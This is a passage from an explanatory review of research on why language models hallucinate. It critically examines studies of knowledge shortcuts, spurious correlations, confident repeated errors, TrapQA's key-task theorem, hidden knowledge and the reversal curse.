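2. Collect the rows in the other datasets that are most similar to that row, using the same two measures and the same two kinds of group.
3. Take the model's answer, A₀, and generate five more, A₁ to A₅. Continue only if the average difference, (1/5) Σ (1 − Sim(A₀, A_l)), is above 0.2.
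4. List the words of A₀ that are in neither the context nor the question. Continue only if there are any.
5. Flag the answer if its words overlap with those of the rows collected in step 2.

The paper is inconsistent about two of these steps. Its equation for step 3 has "at most 0.2", which would keep the stable answers, but its pseudocode and explanation require a large difference. Step 5 compares only the new words from step 4 according to the explanation, but the whole answer according to the formula. Under the formula, a word copied from the context could trigger the flag if the answer also contained a new word.

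In the paper's main worked example, the correct answer is "accessory organs". Before pruning, the four recorded answers are "liver", "assistant organ", "adrenal and pancreatic gland" and "compartment". The third counts as a knowledge-shortcut hallucination because "gland" appears in four trivia rows similar to the question. These rows are about insulin, adrenaline, the thyroid, and seals and their relatives, whose mammary glands can retract into the body.

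After pruning, the answers are "an accessory organ", "liver", "accessory organ" and "attached organ". Two are now essentially right, and "gland" no longer appears. The scores exaggerate the improvement a little. "Attached organ" has a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 with the correct answer because they share one of three words once plurals are reduced to singulars. "Assistant organ" also shares one of three words but scores zero.

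The example doesn't show that the trivia rows caused the error. "Gland" is an ordinary word in biology, and the 11,679 science rows, which the algorithm left alone, almost certainly contain it too. The fine-tuned models had also learned English from a large amount of web text before being trained on any of these datasets. To test the explanation, the researchers could have deleted the four rows and retrained the model several times to see how often it still produced "gland."

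A match can also occur by chance. Taking 50 rows from each of three datasets, by each of two measures, could give up to 300 rows, and many unrelated words will appear somewhere in that much text. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how often a random wrong answer would match. The detector also never checks the correct answer, so it could flag a right answer in unfamiliar wording.

Step 3 discards answers that stay the same, so the detector will miss a strong shortcut if it produces the same wrong answer every time, a case the next section considers. The answers it keeps are more like guesses. Some may be unlucky draws, since the models picked each token at random from their 50 most probable candidates. Wang and colleagues chose 50 similar rows to match that setting, but the two numbers are unrelated.

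### What pruning changed

The researchers used GPT-2 models with 124, 350 and 774 million parameters, fine-tuning one set from pretrained weights and training another from scratch. They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They tested the models on 600 science questions, which they call related, and 513 questions from a separate hallucination dataset, which they call unrelated.

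Their main result is that pruning reduced knowledge-shortcut hallucinations by 6.5% in the fine-tuned 774-million-weight model. Pruning also reduced them in TinyLlama, regardless of how many similar rows the detector used. The effect was poor in the smallest GPT-2 model, even when they repeated the experiment. They suggest that this model is too small to learn the shortcuts. That is possible, but a method with no reliable effect could produce the same result.

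A reduction of 6.5% may also be a small number of answers. If the detector had, hypothetically, flagged 200 answers before pruning, the reduction would be 13. Two models trained on identical data with different random seeds could easily differ by that much. The researchers say that their repeat run agrees well with the first, which supports the result, but two runs give little idea of how much results normally vary.

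The table shows how large that variation can be. It gives the average Jaccard similarity between the models' answers and the correct ones on the related test, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | First run, before pruning | First run, after | Second run, before pruning | Second run, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 774M | 0.622 | 0.625 | 0.612 | 0.620 |
| Fine-tuned, 350M | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.504 |
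| Fine-tuned, 124M | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.340 | 0.321 |
| From scratch, 774M | 0.713 | 0.715 | 0.714 | 0.719 |
| From scratch, 350M | 0.644 | 0.662 | 0.655 | 0.665 |
| From scratch, 124M | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Pruning raised the fine-tuned 774M model's score by 0.004 in one run and 0.008 in the other. Both gains were smaller than the 0.010 difference between the two runs before pruning, even though both models were trained on the same data. In the smallest model trained from scratch, pruning lowered the score in the first run and raised it by about as much in the second. On the unrelated test, pruning also changed scores only slightly, raising some and lowering others.

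One set of figures in the fine-tuned 350M results is probably mislabeled. On two other similarity measures, the first run's figures after pruning match the second run's figures before pruning to five decimal places, and two separately trained models would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

The evidence that pruning removes a particular kind of hallucination is weak, though this doesn't show that pruning fails. Pruning does seem to do little harm to the answers, which Wang and colleagues also wanted to establish.

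### Other explanations for the results

Wang and colleagues added the other datasets to the science data one at a time. As they did so, more of the answers to science questions moved away from the correct answer than towards it. They would expect this result if similar rows in the other datasets misled the models, and they conclude from it that knowledge-shortcut hallucinations are widespread.

Dilution could have the same effect. With all four datasets, science makes up 25% of the training rows. If the amount of training stayed the same, the models were trained on each science row about a quarter as often. They might have done worse even if the added rows had shared no words with science. A fair comparison would add the same number of very dissimilar rows.

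The pruning experiment lacks a similar control. The algorithm removed 189 of 47,132 rows, but the researchers don't report removing 189 random rows for comparison. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether the effect came from removing similar rows, removing any 189 rows, or retraining the model.

Using this detector to judge this algorithm is also somewhat circular. The algorithm removes rows in other datasets that resemble the science questions, and the detector counts words from such rows. If the detector searches the pruned data, its count can fall even when the model's answers have not changed, because there is less text for them to match. The effect could be larger than a loss of 0.5% suggests, since most of the deleted rows are those that appeared in the most lists of similar rows. The paper's notation suggests that the detector searched the original datasets, which would avoid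 this problem, but its description does not confirm this.

Even a well-controlled result would concern a different kind of error from the earlier cases. A model that reads a passage containing "accessory organs" and answers "adrenal and pancreatic gland" has produced a faithfulness hallucination. McKenna and colleagues found a similar error in much larger models, where remembered statements led the models to misjudge what a text implied. To learn whether similar rows also distort factual recall, the researchers would need to ask the questions without the passages, using facts that the models had already recalled correctly.

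## Surnames and birthplaces: confident errors from spurious correlations

People may guess that someone whose surname ends in "kov" was born in Russia. The guess is often right, but a surname does not determine a birthplace. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind KSHSeek, studied what happens when a language model learns links like this from true text. They asked questions without a passage containing the answer, and they set the strength of the misleading association.

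### Invented people with predictable surnames

The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the training text consisted of short biographies, and everything in it was true of these people. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 people, then on questions and answers about 5,000 of those people.

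Each surname had a matching value for an attribute, such as a birth city. With probability ρ (rho), a person got the city that matched their surname. Otherwise, the city was a random pick from the full list.

Suppose the list has 100 cities and the surname Howell matches Camden. At ρ = 0, about one Howell in 100 comes from Camden, so the surname doesn't help predict the birthplace. At ρ = 0.9, about 90 in 100 do, and the other ten come from cities across the list.

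Suppose a user asks about a Howell who is not in the training text. At ρ = 0, a model that has learned these frequencies gives every city a probability of 1%, and its answer changes from one attempt to the next. At ρ = 0.9, it gives Camden about 90% and nearly always names it. The real models followed this pattern. As ρ rose, their answers about unknown people were more often the city associated with the surname.

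Whether "Camden" is an error is debatable. To create unknown people for one test, the researchers changed the middle names of known ones. These invented people have no birthplace, so any city counts as a hallucination. If they had come from the same population as everyone else, "Camden" would have been right about 90% of the time. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can separate recalled answers from inferred ones, which is not quite the same as separating true answers from false ones.

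### Detectors that lose their signal

Researchers often evaluate a hallucination detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues tested five detectors. One used *perplexity*, which is high when the model gave its own answer a low probability. For an answer of N tokens, it is

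exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

Two others used entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The remaining two were a linear probe and a score calculated from attention.

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were unreliable. The example shows why. If a city's name is one token, perplexity is 1/p. For an unknown Howell, perplexity falls from 100 at ρ = 0 to about 1.1 at ρ = 0.9. For a Howell whose birthplace the model has memorised, it is close to 1 at both values. Ordinary variation in the model's confidence can hide the small gap that remains at ρ = 0.9.

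The linear probe's decline is more surprising, because a probe uses the model's internal activations and could in principle detect signs of recall that the probabilities don't show. One possible reason is that when the surname gives the right city for nine people in ten, training puts little pressure on the model to memorise each person separately. The model may then produce "Camden" in the same way for known and unknown Howells, leaving the probe little to detect.

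The results were similar when the researchers further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on a mixture of biographies and web text. They also tested a clue unrelated to names by making one wording of a question usually ask about a person's profession. Perplexity's AUROC was about 1.0 without this link and fell sharply as the link grew stronger. This gives some support to the idea, which Dang and colleagues' results also raised, that the form of a question can trigger a confident answer.

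### Models that stop refusing

The researchers then tried to teach the models to abstain. They added questions about unknown people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. The names of the unknown people followed the same distribution as those of the known people, so the models could not learn to abstain based on surname.

As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known ones. This happened at every size from about 100 million to 1 billion weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling up does not help, but even their largest model is small by current standards.

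The fall in correct answers about known people came almost entirely from unnecessary refusals. In a detailed test of one mid-sized model, wrong answers about known people were very rare, even at ρ = 0.9.

If the surname shortcut overrode stored facts, the model would answer "Camden" for a known Howell born in Boston, who is an exception to the pattern. The test found little sign of this. The correlation made the model answer confidently when it had no fact to recall, and made known people harder to tell from unknown ones, but it did not visibly replace facts with guesses. However, the model had learned to refuse, so some of its refusals may have hidden errors it would otherwise have made.

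Refusal training did not carry over between attributes either. Models that learned to say "I don't know" about some attributes of unknown people still answered questions about the others. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, however, models that learned to abstain on mathematics also abstained on factual questions. They used reinforcement learning and started from existing language models, and either difference might explain why the results differ.

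### From invented people to GPT-5

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using questions from SimpleQA. They could not control ρ in these models' training data, so they substituted co-occurrence in Wikipedia. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and sorted these answers into five groups by J, the Jaccard similarity between the set of articles that mention the question's subject and the set that mention the answer. In groups with a higher J, models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often. The researchers could run the full set of detectors only on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Every detector did worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group.

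In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The value of J between "computer scientist" and the Association is 0.0785, about eight times the 0.0099 for the Academy. For Adve's name, both values are tiny (0.0006 and 0.0002). The model may have relied on her profession instead of a fact about her, much as the small models relied on a surname.

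This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody set the value of J and many other things vary with it. Famous subjects appear with their answers in more articles, and models may be more confident about famous subjects anyway. J also includes the link between a subject and its correct answer, while ρ measures only the misleading pattern. Ni and colleagues found that right answers usually have the stronger links. When a model lacks the answer, its guesses may also be scattered and weakly linked to the question, so consistency would rise with J even if strong links had no effect. The detectors' decline is more persuasive, because they separated right answers from wrong ones less well where the links were strong.

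Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used a more direct test. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about 12,293 real facts, then blocked each model's attention to the name in the question. If this changed the probabilities for a wrong answer more than it did on average for right ones, they called the error *associated*, meaning it depended heavily on the name. They give the example of a model naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. They called the other errors *unassociated*.

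About 16% of Llama's errors were associated errors. The share was nearly 30% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, so these errors may matter more in ordinary use than you would expect from the overall share.

For Llama, detectors had an AUROC of 0.86–0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48–0.69 on associated ones. Refusal training was also less effective on associated errors. When trained and tested on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions, compared with 33% when trained and tested on associated ones.

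These results, which come from real facts, agree well with those on invented people. But an error can depend on a name without coming from a spurious correlation. For example, if the training text contained a false statement about Obama's birthplace, the resulting error would also depend on his name.

### Why a model that generalises uses the correlation

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about a much simpler learner, *kernel regression*. It predicts a new point's label from the labels of the training points, usually giving more weight to similar points. Here each label is +1 or −1, and the size of the prediction, |f(x)|, serves as the learner's confidence. The detector flags a prediction as a hallucination if this is below a threshold.

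The points lie on a sphere, and each has a label of +1 or −1. In some regions, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time, as a surname might predict a country. Elsewhere, both labels are equally likely, so the learner can get a point's label right reliably only by memorising it, like a birthday. The average label at a point is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 (or −0.98) in the predictable regions and 0 elsewhere.

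The table shows the approximate confidence of three learners when there is plenty of training data.

| Learner | Pattern, seen point | Pattern, unseen point | No pattern, seen point | No pattern, unseen point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorises only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does both | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that only generalises is penalised for complicated predictions, so it ignores individual labels and learns the average. It confidently gives the wrong label to the 1% of training points that break the pattern, which is a true case of an association displacing a fact. The learner that only memorises uses a kernel so narrow that each training point affects almost nothing but itself. A detector can easily flag everything this learner has not seen, but the learner is useless for predicting anything new.

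A language model must both store arbitrary facts and handle new sentences. A learner that does both fits every training label exactly and still predicts well elsewhere, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. It has no confidence in its guess at an unseen point unless there is a pattern, in which case its confidence is about 0.98 and the detector misses the guess at any threshold below that.

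The theorem covers only thresholds below 0.98. According to the table, a threshold of 0.99 would separate seen points from unseen ones for the learner that does both. If the pattern held 90% of the time, confidence in unseen points would be only 0.8, leaving a wider gap. The argument therefore shows that a stronger correlation makes detection harder, but does not show that detection is impossible. It also extends to neural networks only in the idealised limit of infinitely wide layers.

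### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

The KSHSeek detector searches for knowledge shortcuts only among answers that vary, but Wang and colleagues found that stronger associations made answers more stable. KSHSeek generates five more answers and continues only if they differ from the original by more than 0.2 on average. In the Howell example, at ρ = 0.9, each new answer has about a 90% chance of being "Camden". If any other city counts as completely different, at least two of the five answers must name one. This happens about 8% of the time, so the detector would discard about 92% of the "Camden" answers before looking for a shortcut.

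Shortcuts could cause both stable and varying errors. A weak association might slightly favour one of several plausible answers, so its errors would vary. But the evidence for stable errors is stronger, at least when the association is strong, because it comes from a controlled experiment. Wang and colleagues did not test KSHSeek's detector, so nobody has compared the two approaches on the same errors.

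But a repeated error does not prove that the model used a shortcut. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 random samples as well as in its most probable answer. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while errors that varied between samples were much rarer.

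*Semantic entropy*, a detector that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on varying errors and 0.36–0.54 on repeated ones. This drop largely results from the test's design, since the researchers selected the repeated errors for their lack of variation. They also trained small neural networks to spot errors from a model's activations. These probes do not depend on variation between samples. When trained and tested on the same dataset, they had an AUROC of 0.86–0.96 on varying errors and 0.75–0.86 on repeated ones, so the activations still contained a useful signal about many repeated errors.

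Adding a probe on a second model's activations improved detection of repeated errors in every test. When Qwen 2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes these errors. The two models probably trained on much of the same web text, so the low overlap is some evidence against widespread myths or associations as the main cause. But Llama, the larger model, may have known more of the answers.

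### High confidence about known facts

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it has learned. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as a pupil's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above it. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

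Chance alone does not explain these errors. The researchers compared the confident errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on trivia questions after two different introductions. With confidence measured by probability, the two sets of errors had a Jaccard similarity of 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found a similar range of 9–43% and also used more natural prompts, including some that asked the model to be accurate. A probe trained specifically on confident errors about known facts did 1–5% better than general methods.

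Neither study traced the errors to an association in the training data. These errors differ from those about invented people because the model could produce the right answer but failed to do so when the prompt changed. A high-confidence error could therefore come from a spurious correlation, but the confidence alone does not show that it did.

### Stating uncertainty instead of refusing

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite the study of invented people as evidence that models often lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones, even in their activations. They call this ability discrimination and distinguish it from calibration. A model that is 90% confident that each Howell comes from Camden is perfectly calibrated if 90% of Howells do, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 10% who don't.

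When a model's confidence does not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining at low confidence also discards many right answers. In a simulation, a model starts with 25% wrong answers and abstains when its confidence is low. With an AUROC of 0.71, it can reduce wrong answers to 5% only by also giving up 52% of its right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still gives up about 28%.

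Other evidence suggests the activations contain more information than this argument implies. Tan and colleagues' probes did much better than chance on repeated errors. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that detectors flagged hedged answers and abstentions more often than confident errors. But for confident errors that no rewording corrected, signals from inside the model were more informative than its output.

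Yona and colleagues propose that models state their uncertainty instead of abstaining. For an unknown person named Howell, "probably Camden" would be more useful than a refusal and less misleading than an unqualified "Camden". But they measure a model's uncertainty by how often its repeated answers contradict each other, so a model whose shortcut produces the same wrong answer every time has no measured uncertainty to express. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only expanding the model's knowledge can address them.

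## Einstein or Fermi: facts the model knows but does not use

Giving a model more knowledge will not prevent an error if it already has the relevant fact and fails to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model choosing between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The question describes a physicist who taught at a university and did important work in modern physics, but who "did not formulate" special relativity, which rules out Einstein. The model may still name him, they suggest, because its training text so often links him with special relativity.

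The example is hypothetical, like the one about Toronto, but the researchers also wrote 2,925 questions of the same kind. These make up most of their test, TrapQA.

### Errors despite correct probe answers

To write the questions, Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and looked for very similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both people, then added a fact that rules out one. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Einstein and Edward Witten.

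The researchers asked two probe questions in separate conversations, in this case whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. A model that answers both correctly has the facts it needs to choose Witten. The researchers tested four models without web search, each at two levels of reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with profiles supplied | Share of wrong answers with both probes right |
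|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 0% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | None | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | On | 10.56% | 0% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50% | 0% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15% | 0% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 0% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 0% | 53.00% |

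Errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, so the models could make the comparison when given the facts. That would also happen if they had not known the facts beforehand, so the last column is more informative. It gives the share of wrong answers that came on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly, which ranged from 36.26% to 80.43%.

Missing knowledge still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning got 6.25% of the questions wrong when it answered both probes correctly, and 37.20% when it did not. Most of its errors fall in the first group only because that group contains 87% of the questions.

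The probes are also yes-or-no questions, so a model can pass them by guessing. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other will get both probes right half the time, so there should be about as many lucky passes as questions with exactly one correct probe. Claude with low reasoning got exactly one probe right on 667 questions and answered 266 of those questions wrongly. If it had a similar number of lucky passes and answered them wrongly at the same rate, they would account for about 266 of its 424 errors with both probes right. For Gemini with low reasoning, the same calculation accounts for only about 16 of 57 such errors.

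This calculation probably overestimates the effect of luck, because some wrong probe answers are settled false beliefs rather than guesses. For Claude with high reasoning, it predicts 107 errors after lucky passes, but the model made only 66 errors on questions where it answered both probes correctly. Luck could therefore explain a good part of the last column, but not all of it. The evidence is strongest for Gemini, but Gemini also wrote the questions, which may have affected its scores.

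All eight configurations failed on the same ten questions. For one of these questions, the right answer is Jennifer Doudna and the wrong answer is Frances Arnold. Hu and colleagues take these failures as a sign that different models share shortcuts, but a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result.

### The key-task theorem

Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a simplified model of how an answer arises. A *key* is a feature of the prompt that the model picks up on, and a *task* is the relation it then retrieves. In the Einstein example, one path runs from special relativity to the man who formulated it, and the other runs from the words "did not formulate" to someone else. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z adds up the contributions of all such paths:

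P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Let π(k, t) be how often a key and task occur together in the pretraining text, as a share of all such pairs. With s for the shortcut and c for the correct path, the theorem says that, approximately,

P(y_s | z) / P(y_c | z) ≥ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k_c, t_c)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y_c | z; k_c, t_c)] ≥ 1

Suppose, with invented counts, that the training text contains 5,000 passages that support the path to Einstein and 100 that support the path to Fermi, a ratio of 50 to 1. If each path leads to its own answer with equal certainty, the model favours Einstein by the same ratio and names him about 98% of the time.

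The theorem's result depends on the assumption that the prompt does not change the odds between the two candidates. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a prompt are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times better the prompt fits one candidate than the other. The theorem assumes this factor is 1. If the description instead fits Fermi 200 times better than Einstein, the odds on Einstein fall from 50:1 to 1:4, and the model names him only 20% of the time.

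This assumes much of the conclusion. If the evidence in the prompt has no effect, the model must follow the more frequent path, and Hu and colleagues define a shortcut partly by its higher frequency. Taken literally, the assumption also means that more clues pointing to Fermi would never change the answer.

Hu and colleagues say that the assumption fits cases where the two keys rarely appeared together in training. Where they appeared together, the model may have learned which one matters and avoid the error. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute without access to the training text, because any correct answer can be explained by saying that the assumption did not apply.

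They also prove a weaker version of the theorem, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of up to B. The shortcut still outweighs the correct path if its advantage in the training text is greater than B². With an advantage of 50, this holds for any B up to about 7. If B is 8, the prompt can shift the odds by a factor of 64, and the theorem no longer guarantees an error.

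Hu and colleagues found that all eight configurations made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, for example, was wrong on 8.20% of these questions and 13.52% of the others. A simple reading of the theorem would suggest the opposite, because famous people appear more often in training text. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a specific link, such as one between a scientist and an award. That may be right, but they did not count such links in any training text. Models may also know more about famous people, which would make those people easier to rule out.

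### Walking to the car wash

The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions in which an obvious choice breaks a practical requirement. Hu and colleagues introduce the idea with an example in which someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. On the 500 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 16.2% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 3.6% and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat 36.4%.

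In these cases the model chooses an action and does not have to recall an obscure fact, so they are not factual hallucinations in the usual sense. But the car wash question has allowed a more direct test of the theorem's assumption. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the odds that seven open models gave to walking and driving as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car.

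The models' preference for walking declined with distance along much the same curve for both trips. If the need for the car had determined their answers, they would have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. The curve for the car wash was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 natural-log units, so the odds of driving were between 7 and 24,000 times higher, but six of the seven models still preferred walking at 100 metres.

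The prompt shifts the odds, sometimes enormously, so the assumption is false for these models on this question. The broader idea that a strong prior preference can outweigh the evidence is better supported. But nobody has traced the preference for walking to counts in the training text, and the experiment did not include questions about scientists.

Li and colleagues also show that a right answer may not mean the model used the relevant fact. A model might say "drive" because it has noticed that the car must be there, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash helps distinguish these explanations, since the right answer is then to walk. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios like this and tested ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the more demanding option when the requirement applied, but also chose it 18% of the time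 when it did not, compared with 10% for people. Hu and colleagues' everyday questions are not paired in this way, so their error rates may make some models look better than they are.

### Changing how often a model sees a fact

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the TrapQA team, relaxes the assumption by letting the odds depend both on how common each path is and on how strongly the question is tied to it. In one example, a model had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. One clue in the question was Warner Bros. Records, which fits both. Another was that the musician was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that the record label is more strongly linked to him in the training text.

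The researchers tested the role of frequency by further training three existing models on facts about 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in one. They varied how often one of the shared facts appeared in the training data for one person relative to the other, and preference for that person rose with exposure in all three models. On a logarithmic scale, the effect grew from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2.

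This is the causal evidence that TrapQA lacks, because the researchers controlled the exposure. But the effect is a shift in preference, which was small in Llama 3.2, so it is unclear how many answers it would change.

Tong and colleagues also sorted errors by type, using probe questions and repeated answers. On TrapQA's scientist questions, where the model had shown it could recall the relevant facts, they attributed 57% of errors to a competing association and 26% to answers that changed between attempts. On TriviaQA, an ordinary trivia test, they attributed only 11% to a competing association, 37% to missing knowledge and 48% to false beliefs. They used different sorting rules for each test, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply TrapQA's percentages to everyday use. TrapQA's questions deliberately make two very similar people compete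 as answers, much as a rare fact competes with a common one with similar wording in overshadowing.

### Ignorance and error

Before TrapQA, Simhi and colleagues had separated ignorance from error using questions without answer options. They treated a fact as known if a model gave the right answer in its most probable response and in all five random samples. When they changed the prompt, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4–24% of these known facts wrong.

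The highest error rates came after prompts that contained false answers to other questions, but errors also occurred after a request for "entirely factual and precise" answers. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after this request. The prompt with the request had one worked example instead of the original three, which may explain some of the errors.

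Adding an instruction to answer accurately despite any problems in the text corrected 9–51% of errors on known facts, but at most 3.2% of errors on facts the models had never produced. This supports using different remedies for the two kinds of error. Part of the contrast comes from how the questions were selected, though, since the first group contains only questions the model had always answered correctly under another prompt.

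### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

A model may also hold a fact that none of its answers reveal. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair right answers to a question with wrong ones, and define the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its activations. They say the model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the output.

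One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the expected answer, "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two right candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, while the probe did so in all eight and put "Volvo Buses" first.

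This looks very much like a knowledge shortcut, in which a strong link between "B58" and BMW displaces a fact the model has stored. But Gekhman and colleagues did not test the cause. The right answer may also have been easier for the probe to identify because it repeats a word from the question.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best score based on the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Asking the model again or taking a majority vote would not help on these questions. All three models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, so we don't know how large the gap is in leading models.

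### Storage, recall and the reversal curse

The best evidence for larger models comes from Calderon and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all of the facts but failed to recall 11–12%, even with reasoning.

Their results also change the usual explanation of errors on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Rarity therefore seems to impair a leading model's recall more than its storage, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Small models, by contrast, fail to store many facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights had not stored 85% of them, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

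Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When given the description and asked for the name, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

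More text alone may not solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that most facts are rare however much text a developer collects, so many will appear in only one order. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions.

Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction, but only 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models, and it was easier for nine. They infer that the models know the link in both directions but can't always produce it.

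The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options. The model can start from "Oasis" and recall where the band first played, which is the direction it learned, so it doesn't need a stored link from the club to the band. The error is still a failure to use stored knowledge, but the result doesn't show that the model stored the link in both directions.

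The curse involves no misleading association, so it is not itself a knowledge shortcut. It could make a shortcut more likely to determine the answer, though, because a model that can't get from the description to the right name may give another name that it associates with some of the words in the description.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering prevents many of these errors, but its effect varies. On the scientist questions, it cut Claude's error rate from 23.90% to 6.22% and DeepSeek's from 37.23% to 10.56%. It made little difference to GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with more reasoning. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning helped most where recall was weakest, and it narrowed GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

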